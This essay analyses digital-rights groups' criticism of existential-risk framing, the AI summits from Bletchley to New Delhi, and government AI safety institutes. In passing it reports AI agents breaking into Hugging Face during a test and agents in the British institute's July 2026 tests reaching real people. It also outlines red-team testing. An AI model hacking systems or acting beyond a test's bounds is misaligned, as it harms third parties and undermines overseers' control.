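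Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. That works well for cheap measures, but a government considering expensive ones still has to decide how seriously to take the upper end of the range. They also reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. This is itself a forecast about something unprecedented, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay.

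Their other reason is that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A digital-rights group may like this principle, but it could also count against some of the group's own demands. For example, a ban on police cameras limits what manufacturers may sell, and reasonable people disagree about those cameras too.

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to compare dangers without claiming to know their probability. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides revealed, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the share of sides known to have a star, which is one in six. Plausibility is the share that could have one, which is four in six. The difference between Belief and Plausibility shows how much is unknown. An expert who puts an AI catastrophe at 25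 percent may have plenty of evidence on both sides or almost none, and readers can't tell which from that number alone. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

Under this approach, extinction by AI would probably have low Belief and fairly high Plausibility. That is a good reason to fund research that reduces the ignorance, but a weaker reason for drastic measures. AlgorithmWatch could accept much of this. It says it is open to quantitative and forecasting methods if they don't push justice and autonomy aside, and it develops its own systematic methods for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights.

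### Rights as limits on action

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that a theory devoted to preventing extinction is not neutral, though it can look that way because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. The mathematics favours one kind of ethics, they say, because lives are easier to count than dignity. In a note they cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, who described rights as side-constraints in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. These limit what a person or a government may do in pursuit of any goal, and a gain in total value cannot override them because they are not part of that total.

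Suppose a government could cut the risk of extinction by one in a million by reading everyone's private messages to find people planning a pandemic. Under the calculation above, this counts as saving 100 million lives. Someone who treats privacy as a side-constraint will say that the government may not do it, however many lives it would save.

Few rights are that strict in practice. European human-rights law lets governments interfere with privacy where this is necessary and proportionate, so courts weigh privacy against other aims. Nozick himself left open whether side-constraints still hold when breaking them would prevent a moral catastrophe.

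Greaves and MacAskill answer that side-constraints seldom apply to the choices they discuss. A donor who supports AI safety instead of bednets violates nobody's rights, and neither does a graduate who becomes a safety researcher. They doubt that longtermism could justify atrocities, because there is nearly always another way to do a similar amount of good. They write that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. But they think people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high and no serious constraint applies. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen finds the principle behind this "plausible on its face".

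Side-constraints therefore rule out some ways of preventing extinction, but they don't determine how a government should divide its money among the rest. An official who moves a million euros from an anti-discrimination office to a laboratory that tests AI models has not, by that alone, violated anyone's rights. AlgorithmWatch could reply that governments must also protect people from discrimination by others, as European law requires. But European law also requires governments to protect life, and people whom an engineered pandemic might kill could appeal to that duty.

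AlgorithmWatch might do better to object to the way Greaves and MacAskill add up tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of ethical views that reject or restrict such adding. On some of these views, a minute improvement in the prospects of a trillion people cannot outweigh the ruin of one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people accept this kind of adding when they vote or reduce their carbon footprint, since the benefit to any other individual is tiny. They concede in a note that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Digital-rights groups mostly speak for identified people, such as the Dutch parents.

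Even this objection applies mainly to the appeal to the far future. If the risk of extinction this century were 1 percent, each person alive would personally face a serious danger, and nobody would have to add up small benefits to see why it mattered.

### Democratic erosion as a path to collapse

AlgorithmWatch also thinks that longtermists may be focusing on the wrong catastrophes. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and weakened democracies could fail to coordinate, leaving humanity unable to deal with existential threats. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp call this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it far less attention, perhaps because long causal chains are harder to model. They acknowledge that the argument needs empirical research.

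"About as plausible" compares probabilities, and the position paper's basis for that comparison is no better than the expert surveys it criticises. Each extra step also makes a particular chain of events less likely. If each of the three steps had a 30 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of less than 3 percent. The extinction argument has several steps too, so this doesn't favour either side. AlgorithmWatch doesn't mention that many democracies have decayed and researchers can study how it happened, which gives at least the early part of its chain an advantage, because there are past cases to compare with.

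Longtermists have written about political collapse more than the position paper implies. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian state that builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. In their scenario, an AI police force prevents rebellions and an AI army makes a coup impossible. The leader can then hand power to an AI successor with the same goals, and the regime might last as long as civilisation does. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among their "grand challenges". The position paper acknowledges this in a note, but points out that they leave out environmental damage.

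Other longtermists work on institutions directly. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) argues that people who build or shape institutions should treat the long-term future as a key moral priority. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) discusses improving moral values and institutions, as well as indirect ways to reduce existential risk. But it also says the standard case for longtermism focuses on a small set of risks, which supports AlgorithmWatch's complaint about where most of the attention goes.

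In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario, superintelligence comes first and makes a dictatorship permanent. The chain of events AlgorithmWatch describes does not require superintelligence, because governments could start it with software they already have, by scanning crowds or scoring people who claim benefits.

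## The Bletchley summit and the summits after it

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It chose topics and guests to suit its focus on frontier AI, and the programme did not cover the use of AI to scan crowds or score benefit claimants. Digital-rights groups objected to the choice of topics and guests, and they have continued to criticise the summits. Their two main joint texts on existential risk, the letter to Rishi Sunak and the *Le Monde* piece, each appeared within days of a summit.

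### What the summit covered and produced

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the summit's scope to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems. Specialised software was included only if it had similarly dangerous abilities, which excludes a program that looks for fraud in benefit claims.

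The first day had eight roundtables, according to the UK government's programme. Four dealt with risks, and four with what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. A single risk roundtable covered bias, elections, crime and global inequality, and only in terms of how frontier AI would affect them. On the second day Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts.

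The summit's best-known product is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published and 28 countries and the European Union agreed to. The countries list human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues raised by AI and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They then call it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI, and their agenda for joint work covers only those risks, with nothing new planned on rights.

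Governments and companies also agreed on a plan to test the next generation of models before release. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report, which was the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The other countries present agreed to support the report. None of this was binding, and the UK government wrote in the chair's summary that several participants thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". Some suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before deploying them. The chair left both ideas for later summits.

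Most of the criticism is in three texts from those days. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data, wrote the open letter to Sunak with Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions. They released it on Monday 30 October with more than 100 signatories, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International. On the first day of the summit, twelve attending organisations and experts issued a statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Oliver Marsh's article for AlgorithmWatch followed a week later.

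### Remote risks and present ones

The full letter, which the TUC published, describes the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. For millions of people, the signatories write, the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". They mention workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, people under biometric surveillance, and artists and small firms squeezed out by large technology companies. This list is broader than a digital-rights group's usual concerns, no doubt because the unions were involved in it.

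The prime minister had just given the critics a good example in a speech on 26 October. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the extinction statement in full and warned about biological weapons and superintelligence, but later listed a clampdown on "benefit fraudsters" among the ways AI was helping the public sector. Damini Satija, who ran an algorithmic accountability team at Amnesty, replied in an Amnesty International UK press release that he had neglected research on how such systems discriminate. She cited the Dutch scandal and an earlier British trial in which the welfare ministry had unfairly targeted disabled people for fraud investigations.

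Sunak had warned of a speculative danger and advertised a documented one as progress. The warning did not necessarily lead to the advertising. The Dutch tax authorities began scoring parents in 2013, when hardly any politician talked about extinction, and Sunak, who wanted to save money on benefits, had his own reasons to like the software.

On the summit's opening day, ARTICLE 19 made a related complaint about the police. It called on the government to halt and roll back mass surveillance, and said a government that wanted to lead the world on AI safety should have started there. The policing minister had been pressing police chiefs to double their use of retrospective facial recognition, which compares faces in recorded images with a database.

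In its introduction to the summit, the government wrote that the narrow scope was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", including discrimination, misinformation and mass automation. It thought national lawmakers and international bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were better placed to deal with those. Sunak argued for focusing on frontier AI because losing control of AI, though unlikely, would be extremely serious, and the developers themselves were warning of it. He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" it yet and that some experts thought it would never happen.

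This is a fairly convincing defence of the international agenda. The Council of Europe was negotiating the first treaty between governments on AI and human rights, the EU was finishing the AI Act, and no two-day meeting can cover everything. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, also attributes the summit's scope to the number of forums that already existed, and judges the summit a substantive contribution.

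The defence is much weaker for Britain itself. Officials referred critics to domestic policy, but Sunak had just promised not to "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. That is a reason to be careful about regulating frontier models, but not to delay rules on welfare software, whose faults researchers had been documenting for years. In the communique, participants cited a decade's worth of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security failures, and argued that a need for more research in some areas should not delay rules in others.

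Donelan also argued, on a Politico podcast, that nobody in the global discussions had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". Marsh answered that plenty of well-funded organisations work on exactly that, often with links to leading technologists and their companies. Donelan seems to have meant discussions between governments, so they may have been talking about different things, but Marsh's main point holds either way. He argues that journalists are already drawn to writing about catastrophes, and that governments can be most useful as a counterweight to interests that have money and attention. He names workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling toxic text for ChatGPT, and the residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre may worsen the effects of drought.

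The letter's signatories also consider the future, writing that dealing with today's problems "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". The communique's signatories similarly call action on known harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with later dangers. They go into more detail, naming laws that would require independent testing throughout a system's development and use, make someone liable when things go wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions.

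Each of those laws would also be useful against a dangerous frontier model, which probably explains why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed. Some measures would help more than others. A regulator with inspectors and the power to demand documents can investigate a chatbot as well as a recruitment program. A ban on firing people by algorithm is worth having, but it won't help anyone find out whether a model can assist with a pathogen. Addressing present harms is therefore a good way to build institutions, but some future risks will need separate work.

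### The guest list

The UK government published its final list of participating organisations on 31 October. It included 27 governments, seven international bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, and 46 institutions from academia and civil society. It did not include any trade unions or any of the six groups compared in the table of joint statements near the beginning. At least six of the 46 academic and civil society institutions are known mainly for working on catastrophic risk or funding that work, including the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.

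The unions had some reason to feel slighted. The International Trade Union Confederation, one of the federations that signed the letter, represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already influencing how people are hired and fired, yet working people still had no "seat at the table".

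According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said the guest list was short because Bletchley Park is small and he wanted a tightly focused discussion. The government held four workshops beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. A minister later told the House of Lords, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that hundreds of British stakeholders had contributed in the weeks before the summit.

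The small venue explains why the guest list was short, but the government found room for 40 industry organisations and could have given two of those places to unions. Clifford's second reason is better, because the people who build or test models are the obvious ones to invite to a discussion of whether a model might help with a biological weapon. In that sense, the complaint about participation follows from the complaint about scope. But this reason doesn't explain the guest list for the roundtable on AI in society, where people subject to automated decisions would have known things that the developers did not.

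The critics' press release also described the summit as "dominated by Big Tech". By numbers alone, that is an exaggeration. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that a third of the organisations attending were from industry, and half of those were American. Several of the industry's sharpest critics also attended, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, an American research group that had signed the letter. But headcounts don't measure influence, and the second day's meeting with Sunak was much smaller.

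ARTICLE 19 went further than the letter and suggested that Britain's record on surveillance explained why the government had "carefully selected" its guests. It offered no evidence of this motive, and the organisers' wish to discuss frontier models is enough to explain the selection.

The twelve signatories of the communique called their text the view of "a limited few" because the government had invited only a small part of the civil society that works on AI. They asked the government to bring in more people from outside the richer countries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) describes the signatories as coming from Britain and the United States. The digital-rights groups of continental Europe, which had spent two years working on the AI Act, had nobody there.

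### Companies and the rules for them

Critics objected to the power of companies that were helping to write their own rules. The letter's signatories said frontier systems come from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Abby Burke of Open Rights Group accused the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set the country's agenda.

Sunak and his critics used the same phrase. He said that the state should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", and six days later the communique said that companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". Both wanted somebody independent to test the models, but they differed over who should set the terms, as the added word "assign" suggests. Sunak wanted the state to test models that companies had agreed to hand over, and he was proud that they trusted Britain with privileged access. The communique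 called for regulators and researchers to decide the terms of access, and for "enforceable regulatory mandates" instead of voluntary measures.

Bletchley produced only voluntary commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published safety policies they had written themselves, and the companies present said they would support independent evaluation of their next models. Any of them could later back out without breaking a law. Like Leufer in his complaint about OpenAI, some participants wanted such measures to be legally binding. The lack of binding rules makes the complaint about power the best founded of the three. It does not depend on thinking that frontier risks are remote, and somebody who takes those risks very seriously has more reason to want binding rules.

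Some critics suspected that the word "frontier" was a way to avoid rules. In July 2023, four companies launched an industry body that defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called this a "moving-target term" that shields existing models from regulation. He was right about that definition, because a model would stop being a frontier model as soon as it became the most advanced one. The British government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it included the leading products of the time. It still left out the older and simpler systems that do most of the damage the groups complain about.

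To quantify the imbalance, Marsh wrote that technology companies had spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in the previous year. By his account, the European AI & Society Fund, one of the main philanthropic funders of European groups that work on AI, spends about €2 million a year on advocacy for human rights and democracy.

The first sum is what a whole industry spent on lobbying about every subject, while the second is what one fund spent on one subject, and the groups have other sources of money. But even if only a tenth of the companies' lobbying spending concerned AI, they would still have outspent the fund by more than five to one, so Marsh is very probably right about which side spent more. The figures are less informative about frontier risks, because companies lobbied in Brussels before anybody there spoke of extinction, and the gap would hardly be smaller if nobody ever had. Open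 Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research, which Marsh's colleagues cited two years later, is more relevant, although it is a running total and not a yearly sum.

Marsh presents the lobbying figures as part of the "most cynical" reading, in which companies promote frontier risks to protect their market power and advertise their products. He adds that one doesn't need to be so cynical, because well-meaning technologists will naturally find the newest technology more interesting than dull administrative harms. This milder explanation is easier to believe than Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco, and it supports the same demands on governments.

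### Seoul and Paris

South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in 2024. The British government had announced it as a "mini virtual Summit". In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) place the Seoul summit in a first phase, when the hosts focused on frontier risks, safety research and the networks supporting it, and later on AI in the public interest. The subject changed more clearly with the next two hosts. The AI Now Institute (2026) describes a series that began with safety, then moved to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi.

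| Summit | Main subject | Access for civil society | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | A few invited organisations | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Innovation, public-interest AI, sustainability | A steering committee and working groups, but few places at the main event | Statement by 58 countries, the EU and others |
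| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access to AI | Open to the public, with official civil-society sessions | Declaration by more than 90 countries and organisations |

At the Paris summit the French government, with India as co-chair, moved the discussion away from what the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), an American research group, calls "speculative catastrophic risks". The summit's statement promised AI that is inclusive, sustainable and based on human rights. Digital-rights groups had been asking for this change of focus since 2023.

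Access Now was disappointed all the same. Its response, *AI Action Summit*, has "a missed opportunity" in the title, the same words as the letter it had signed before Bletchley. It thought the statement had the right intentions but no tangible action behind them. In its view, the organisers had concentrated on rapid innovation and left no meaningful space for the risks of the AI industry. They had invited only a few civil-society organisations to the official event, especially from outside Europe and North America, while giving technology companies plenty of time on stage. Access Now also criticised a new coalition for sustainable AI for having neither binding rules nor money. It found that the summit fell short of existing UN General Assembly resolutions, which hold that human-rights law applies to AI from design to use.

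It did welcome one result, a funding initiative called Current AI meant to build AI in the public interest. Some of its partners had also attended the main summit, whereas the European groups had not attended Bletchley.

The Paris summit suggests that the safety framing was not what had kept rights off the agenda. The French hosts dropped that framing, and innovation replaced catastrophe as the main theme, but Access Now's main complaints were still close to those in the letter: civil society had too few seats, companies had too many, and the summit produced nothing enforceable. Its favourable language on human rights was not much of an advance either, because the Bletchley declaration also contains some.

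The safety framing narrowed the agenda at Bletchley, and the British government openly said so. But rights remained marginal at later summits without that framing, so something else must also have kept them there. The most likely explanation is that host governments want investment and cooperation from AI companies, and need them to attend whether the subject is pathogens or economic growth. This fits AI Now's report that the second day of each summit has consistently gone to closed talks between governments and industry, with hardly anyone from civil society present.

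This is an imperfect test for two reasons. First, politics had changed between 2023 and 2025. Access Now describes international debate at the time of the Paris summit as dominated by calls for deregulation, and the week before the summit, Google withdrew ethical guidelines that had kept its AI out of weapons and surveillance. A French summit held in the political climate of 2023 might have treated rights better. Second, the warnings of 2023 may have done lasting damage by convincing governments that AI was immensely powerful and that only a few companies understood it. A minister who believed this could easily move from fearing the technology to wanting as much of it as possible. The groups would have to show that this happened, which they don't attempt in the texts about Paris.

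Rights groups arguably also lost something when the summits stopped being about safety. The Deccan Herald opinion piece *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* describes Bletchley as exclusive, but also as the closest the series has come to concrete commitments with requirements for companies, and to bringing the industry face to face with its critics. "Requirements" overstates what the companies agreed to, since nobody could enforce their promises. Still, fear of frontier models did lead governments to ask companies for access for testing, while the Paris summit's enthusiasm for innovation gave governments little reason to ask for anything.

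### New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit of 16 to 20 February 2026 was the first in the series held outside the rich world. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the participants' declaration, which has seven "Chakras", or pillars, including human capital and broader access to AI for social empowerment. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes that the declaration's principles are voluntary.

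Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) is the harshest verdict on the summit series as a whole from any organisation connected with EDRi, where Amnesty is an Observer. Erika Guevara Rosas, Amnesty's senior director of research, said that the summits had "time and again proven largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for rights. She said India's talk of sovereignty, innovation and "democratisation" had fed a global trend of turning AI into a race for power and growth. Meanwhile the host country was using AI on its own population. Amnesty had documented facial recognition in Hyderabad, and an automated system in the state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing. Guevara Rosas blamed governments, companies and the alliances between them, not extinction warnings.

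Access Now planned two events in New Delhi, according to the programme it published beforehand (Access Now, 2026). One was an evening outside the official agenda, held with AI Now and the Indian Aapti Institute, about what was being left "unsaid in official rooms". The listed speakers included Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. The other event was on the official agenda and dealt with the security of large language models and AI agents. Access Now promised that it would offer concrete experience "instead of abstract warnings". Safety advocates often discuss agents too, and less than five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Access Now had come to the subject through encryption and privacy rather than a theory about superintelligence.

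Other rights organisations liked India's change of emphasis but found it insufficient. *Trust in What We See* (2026), published before the summit by WITNESS, which works with video evidence of abuses, welcomes the attention to poorer countries but calls a focus on development without human rights "incomplete". WITNESS also remembers the Paris summit as dominated by catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with Access Now's account. *India AI Summit*, published afterwards by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, criticised the agenda for never examining AI as a system of power that distributes risks unfairly.

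Participation improved when the Indian government opened the summit to the public and put civil society sessions on the official programme. Hickok and colleagues, who work at the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre and organised one of the accompanying events, credit the government for this. But the summit's organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues call the result a "participation paradox", in which groups are increasingly invited to speak on panels but have almost no part in setting the agenda or making decisions.

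That is a different problem from the one at Bletchley, where the unions could not get in, and changing the summits' subject again would not solve it. Hickok and colleagues trace it to the way governments run the summits, which have no secretariat, no agreed procedure for choosing the next host and nobody who checks whether governments keep their promises. Switzerland was confirmed as host of the 2027 summit in Geneva only in New Delhi, so campaigners had about a year to find out whom to contact about its agenda.

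## Criticism of AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes that governments announced around the first summit have permanent staff, unlike the summits themselves. By November 2025, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India each had one, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Most of the criticism concerns the British institute, which Opinio Juris calls the only well-resourced one. The critics doubt that testing a model in a laboratory, with the company's permission, protects the people they represent.

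### How an institute tests a model

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A company agrees to give the institute access to a model, if possible before release. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised Britain this in 2023.
2. The institute decides which dangers to test for.
3. Its staff run the tests. In benchmarking, they give the model a fixed set of questions and score the answers. In red teaming, people attack the model to find its faults.
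4. The institute reports what it found to the company and, where it thinks this safe, to other governments and the public.
5. The company decides whether to release the model, change it or hold it back.

To test whether a new chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent, the institute might have chemists write the questions a novice would need answered at each stage and specialists grade the replies. If the replies are good, the company can add a filter, delay the launch or do nothing.

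The UK government acknowledged these limits in the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which says that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for release decisions. The government gave two reasons for having the institute anyway: outsiders could not verify the companies' own tests, and only a state can run tests that require very sensitive knowledge, for example about weapons.

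The document lists four areas for early tests: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society include privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute's initial stated remit was therefore wider than that of the Bletchley summit.

### Human-rights measures and AlgorithmWatch's proposals

David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab wrote in *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, a PoliticsHome article for The House magazine, that the testing plans agreed at the summit had "no mention of established human rights measurements or accountability". They feared that the new institute would study frontier models and neglect present-day risks. They wanted AI systems to be assessed for their effect on human rights as well as their technical performance, and they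 wanted binding law so that people harmed by a system could seek justice.

It isn't obvious how an institute would measure this. The human-rights assessment that the digital-rights coalition demanded in 2021 begins with a particular use, but a safety institute often receives a model with no specified use. Its staff can check whether the model gives job applicants with foreign names lower ratings, but not whether an employer will reject them. Nolan and Maryam had found a real gap, but filling it probably requires a second body that inspects employers and welfare offices, more than it requires additional tests at the institute.

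AlgorithmWatch's Marsh saw more use in the institutes. Many people worried that companies could assess their own systems under the EU's AI Act without showing anyone how, and he thought government testing might help against this. He objected to looking only for frontier risks, because an audit can cover the whole process that produces a model. He proposed that the institutes should:

- examine how companies treat their workers, collect their data and affect the environment;
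- work together so that their findings support laws like the AI Act;
- study ways to give citizens a voice in AI development, by combining citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on a question, with methods such as Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public help to write the principles a model learns to follow;
- build coalitions that reach beyond private companies, with aims beyond guidelines and voluntary commitments.

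The proposal on citizens was closer to the government's own plans than Marsh's tone suggests. The founding document mentions possible projects including platforms for public input into training and risk assessment, and tools for finding bias in training data.

The audits of labour and the environment would be much harder. Questioning a chatbot can't reveal what a contractor in Nairobi paid the people who labelled its training data. An auditor would need payrolls and water bills, which a company can refuse to hand over. Someone good at finding security holes may not be good at inspecting working conditions. Marsh's idea needs both legal powers and different staff, but in his article he asks only for the staff.

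The Ada Lovelace Institute is a London research body that studies AI's effects on people and society. Its paper *Safety first?* (2024) called for a law requiring companies to disclose their training data, energy and water use, and labour practices to the UK's AI Safety Institute and other regulators.

For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. It found that affected communities had little part in designing or running AI evaluations, and suggested that governments require more public participation.

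The same researchers suggested keeping some tests secret, since a company that knows the questions can train its model on the answers. Secrecy conflicts with public participation, but a government could have both if members of the public helped choose which harms to test for and specialists wrote the questions. How much the public can add depends on the subject. People who claim benefits know a lot about how an automated adviser might fail them, but most people know nothing about making nerve agents.

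### Testing a model apart from its use

The Ada Lovelace Institute's most basic objection is that a model's safety depends on how it is used. A drug regulator knows what a new medicine is for and who will take it, so a trial can show whether the benefits outweigh the harm. But GPT-4 could go into thousands of products, and testers can learn little about any one of them from the model alone. Even small changes, such as extra training on specialised data, can override its safety features. The institute's researchers warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which an AI safety institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another.

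In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws on the history of safety engineering to argue that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm comes from how software interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings. He adds that software becomes dangerous when it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, and he thinks large language models have this fault by design. He calls a safe frontier model "an oxymoron" and expects that certifying such models would only help companies keep them secret.

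He cites the Peanut Corporation of America as a warning about certificates. When its peanuts tested positive for salmonella, the chief executive had staff repeat the tests until one came back negative. Nine people died, although the company was part of a certification system. The case is a good argument against letting companies test themselves, but a much weaker one against state testing, because an inspector who took separate samples would probably have found the salmonella.

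Dobbe also writes that the real dangers of complex models have nothing to do with their capabilities. Events in the summer of 2026 make this claim hard to defend. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no product or customer, and they could do so because they were good at hacking. But their surroundings mattered too. In the British institute's own tests that July, agents could reach real people only because the testers had given them internet access.

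The value of a laboratory test depends on the kind of harm. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any product that lets users ask. If a model is slightly biased against foreigners, the damage depends on whether an office uses it to pick people for fraud checks and whether anyone reviews the result. Safety institutes are well suited to finding dangers like the nerve agent instructions, while digital-rights groups mostly work on harms that depend on how a model is used.

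### Consent and consequences

By May 2024, three of the four leading developers had failed to give the British institute the access it had requested to their newest models before release, according to press reports cited in *Safety first?*. Companies that did cooperate usually gave access through an API, which let testers send prompts and read the answers. Testers could not see the training data, so it was hard to tell whether a model had dangerous knowledge that their prompts had not brought out.

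Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had predicted the problem at Bletchley. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) called the companies' agreement to testing "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into regulation. She asked whether evaluators would have enough money, access and legal protection to be independent, and said that harmful results must have enforceable consequences. She also asked what would happen to AI products already on sale, which nobody had promised to test.

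Testing of leading systems before release continued despite the refusals, and the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, still lists it first among its tasks. The institute's dependence on the companies did not stop it from speaking publicly about the incident in its July 2026 tests, even though most of the behaviour came from an Anthropic model. This is only one case, however, and the institute also had its own mistake to explain.

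Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute want the AI safety institute and other regulators to have the power to block a release. Their interviewees reported that test results do not always change what companies do, and the researchers call testing "meaningless" without that power. This claim is too strong, because companies sometimes act without an order, as OpenAI did when it dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

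Their own findings also seem to count against the proposal. They ranked the ways a government could use evaluations by how workable each is today, with exploring risks first, investigating a particular company second, and mandatory testing before release last. If tests are too weak to show that a model is safe, it is unclear how an official could rely on them to ban one.

A reasonable answer is that a test can reveal a danger even though it can't prove safety. If a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, that is enough reason to stop its release, however little the testers know about the rest of the model. The researchers add that drug companies produce good evidence because regulators can keep their products off the market, so the power to block an AI model's release would improve the tests. They admit that such a system would be expensive. Comparable regulators typically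 cost more than £100 million a year, and companies might have to pay through fees or levies.

Some safety researchers want a regulator too. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note that Britain created an institute to monitor the risks but did not regulate frontier development. The government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate it but had not done so by July 2025.

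### The institute's new name

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

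In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Neither statement fits the founding document well, since it listed discrimination among the institute's planned tests. Sunak had also promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", beginning with social harms like bias and misinformation, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

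Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the newspaper he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He cited scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and Open Rights Group do not appear to have responded publicly, although all four had signed the *Le Monde* piece on AI days before.

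Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing it, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system is fit for use. As he described them, neither involves testing the leading models for bias. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute found limited evidence that current assurance methods work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

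This is one of the clearer cases of a government taking attention away from a present harm while concentrating on severe risks. But it supports the distraction argument only in part, because the institute also gained a team for fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too. Kyle kept loss of control on the agenda, and his letter cites Bengio's scientific report on it. But the announcement is mainly about crime, national security and economic growth, and it came the week Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. If the government wanted to please Washington, it had reasons to drop the word "bias" that were unrelated to extinction.

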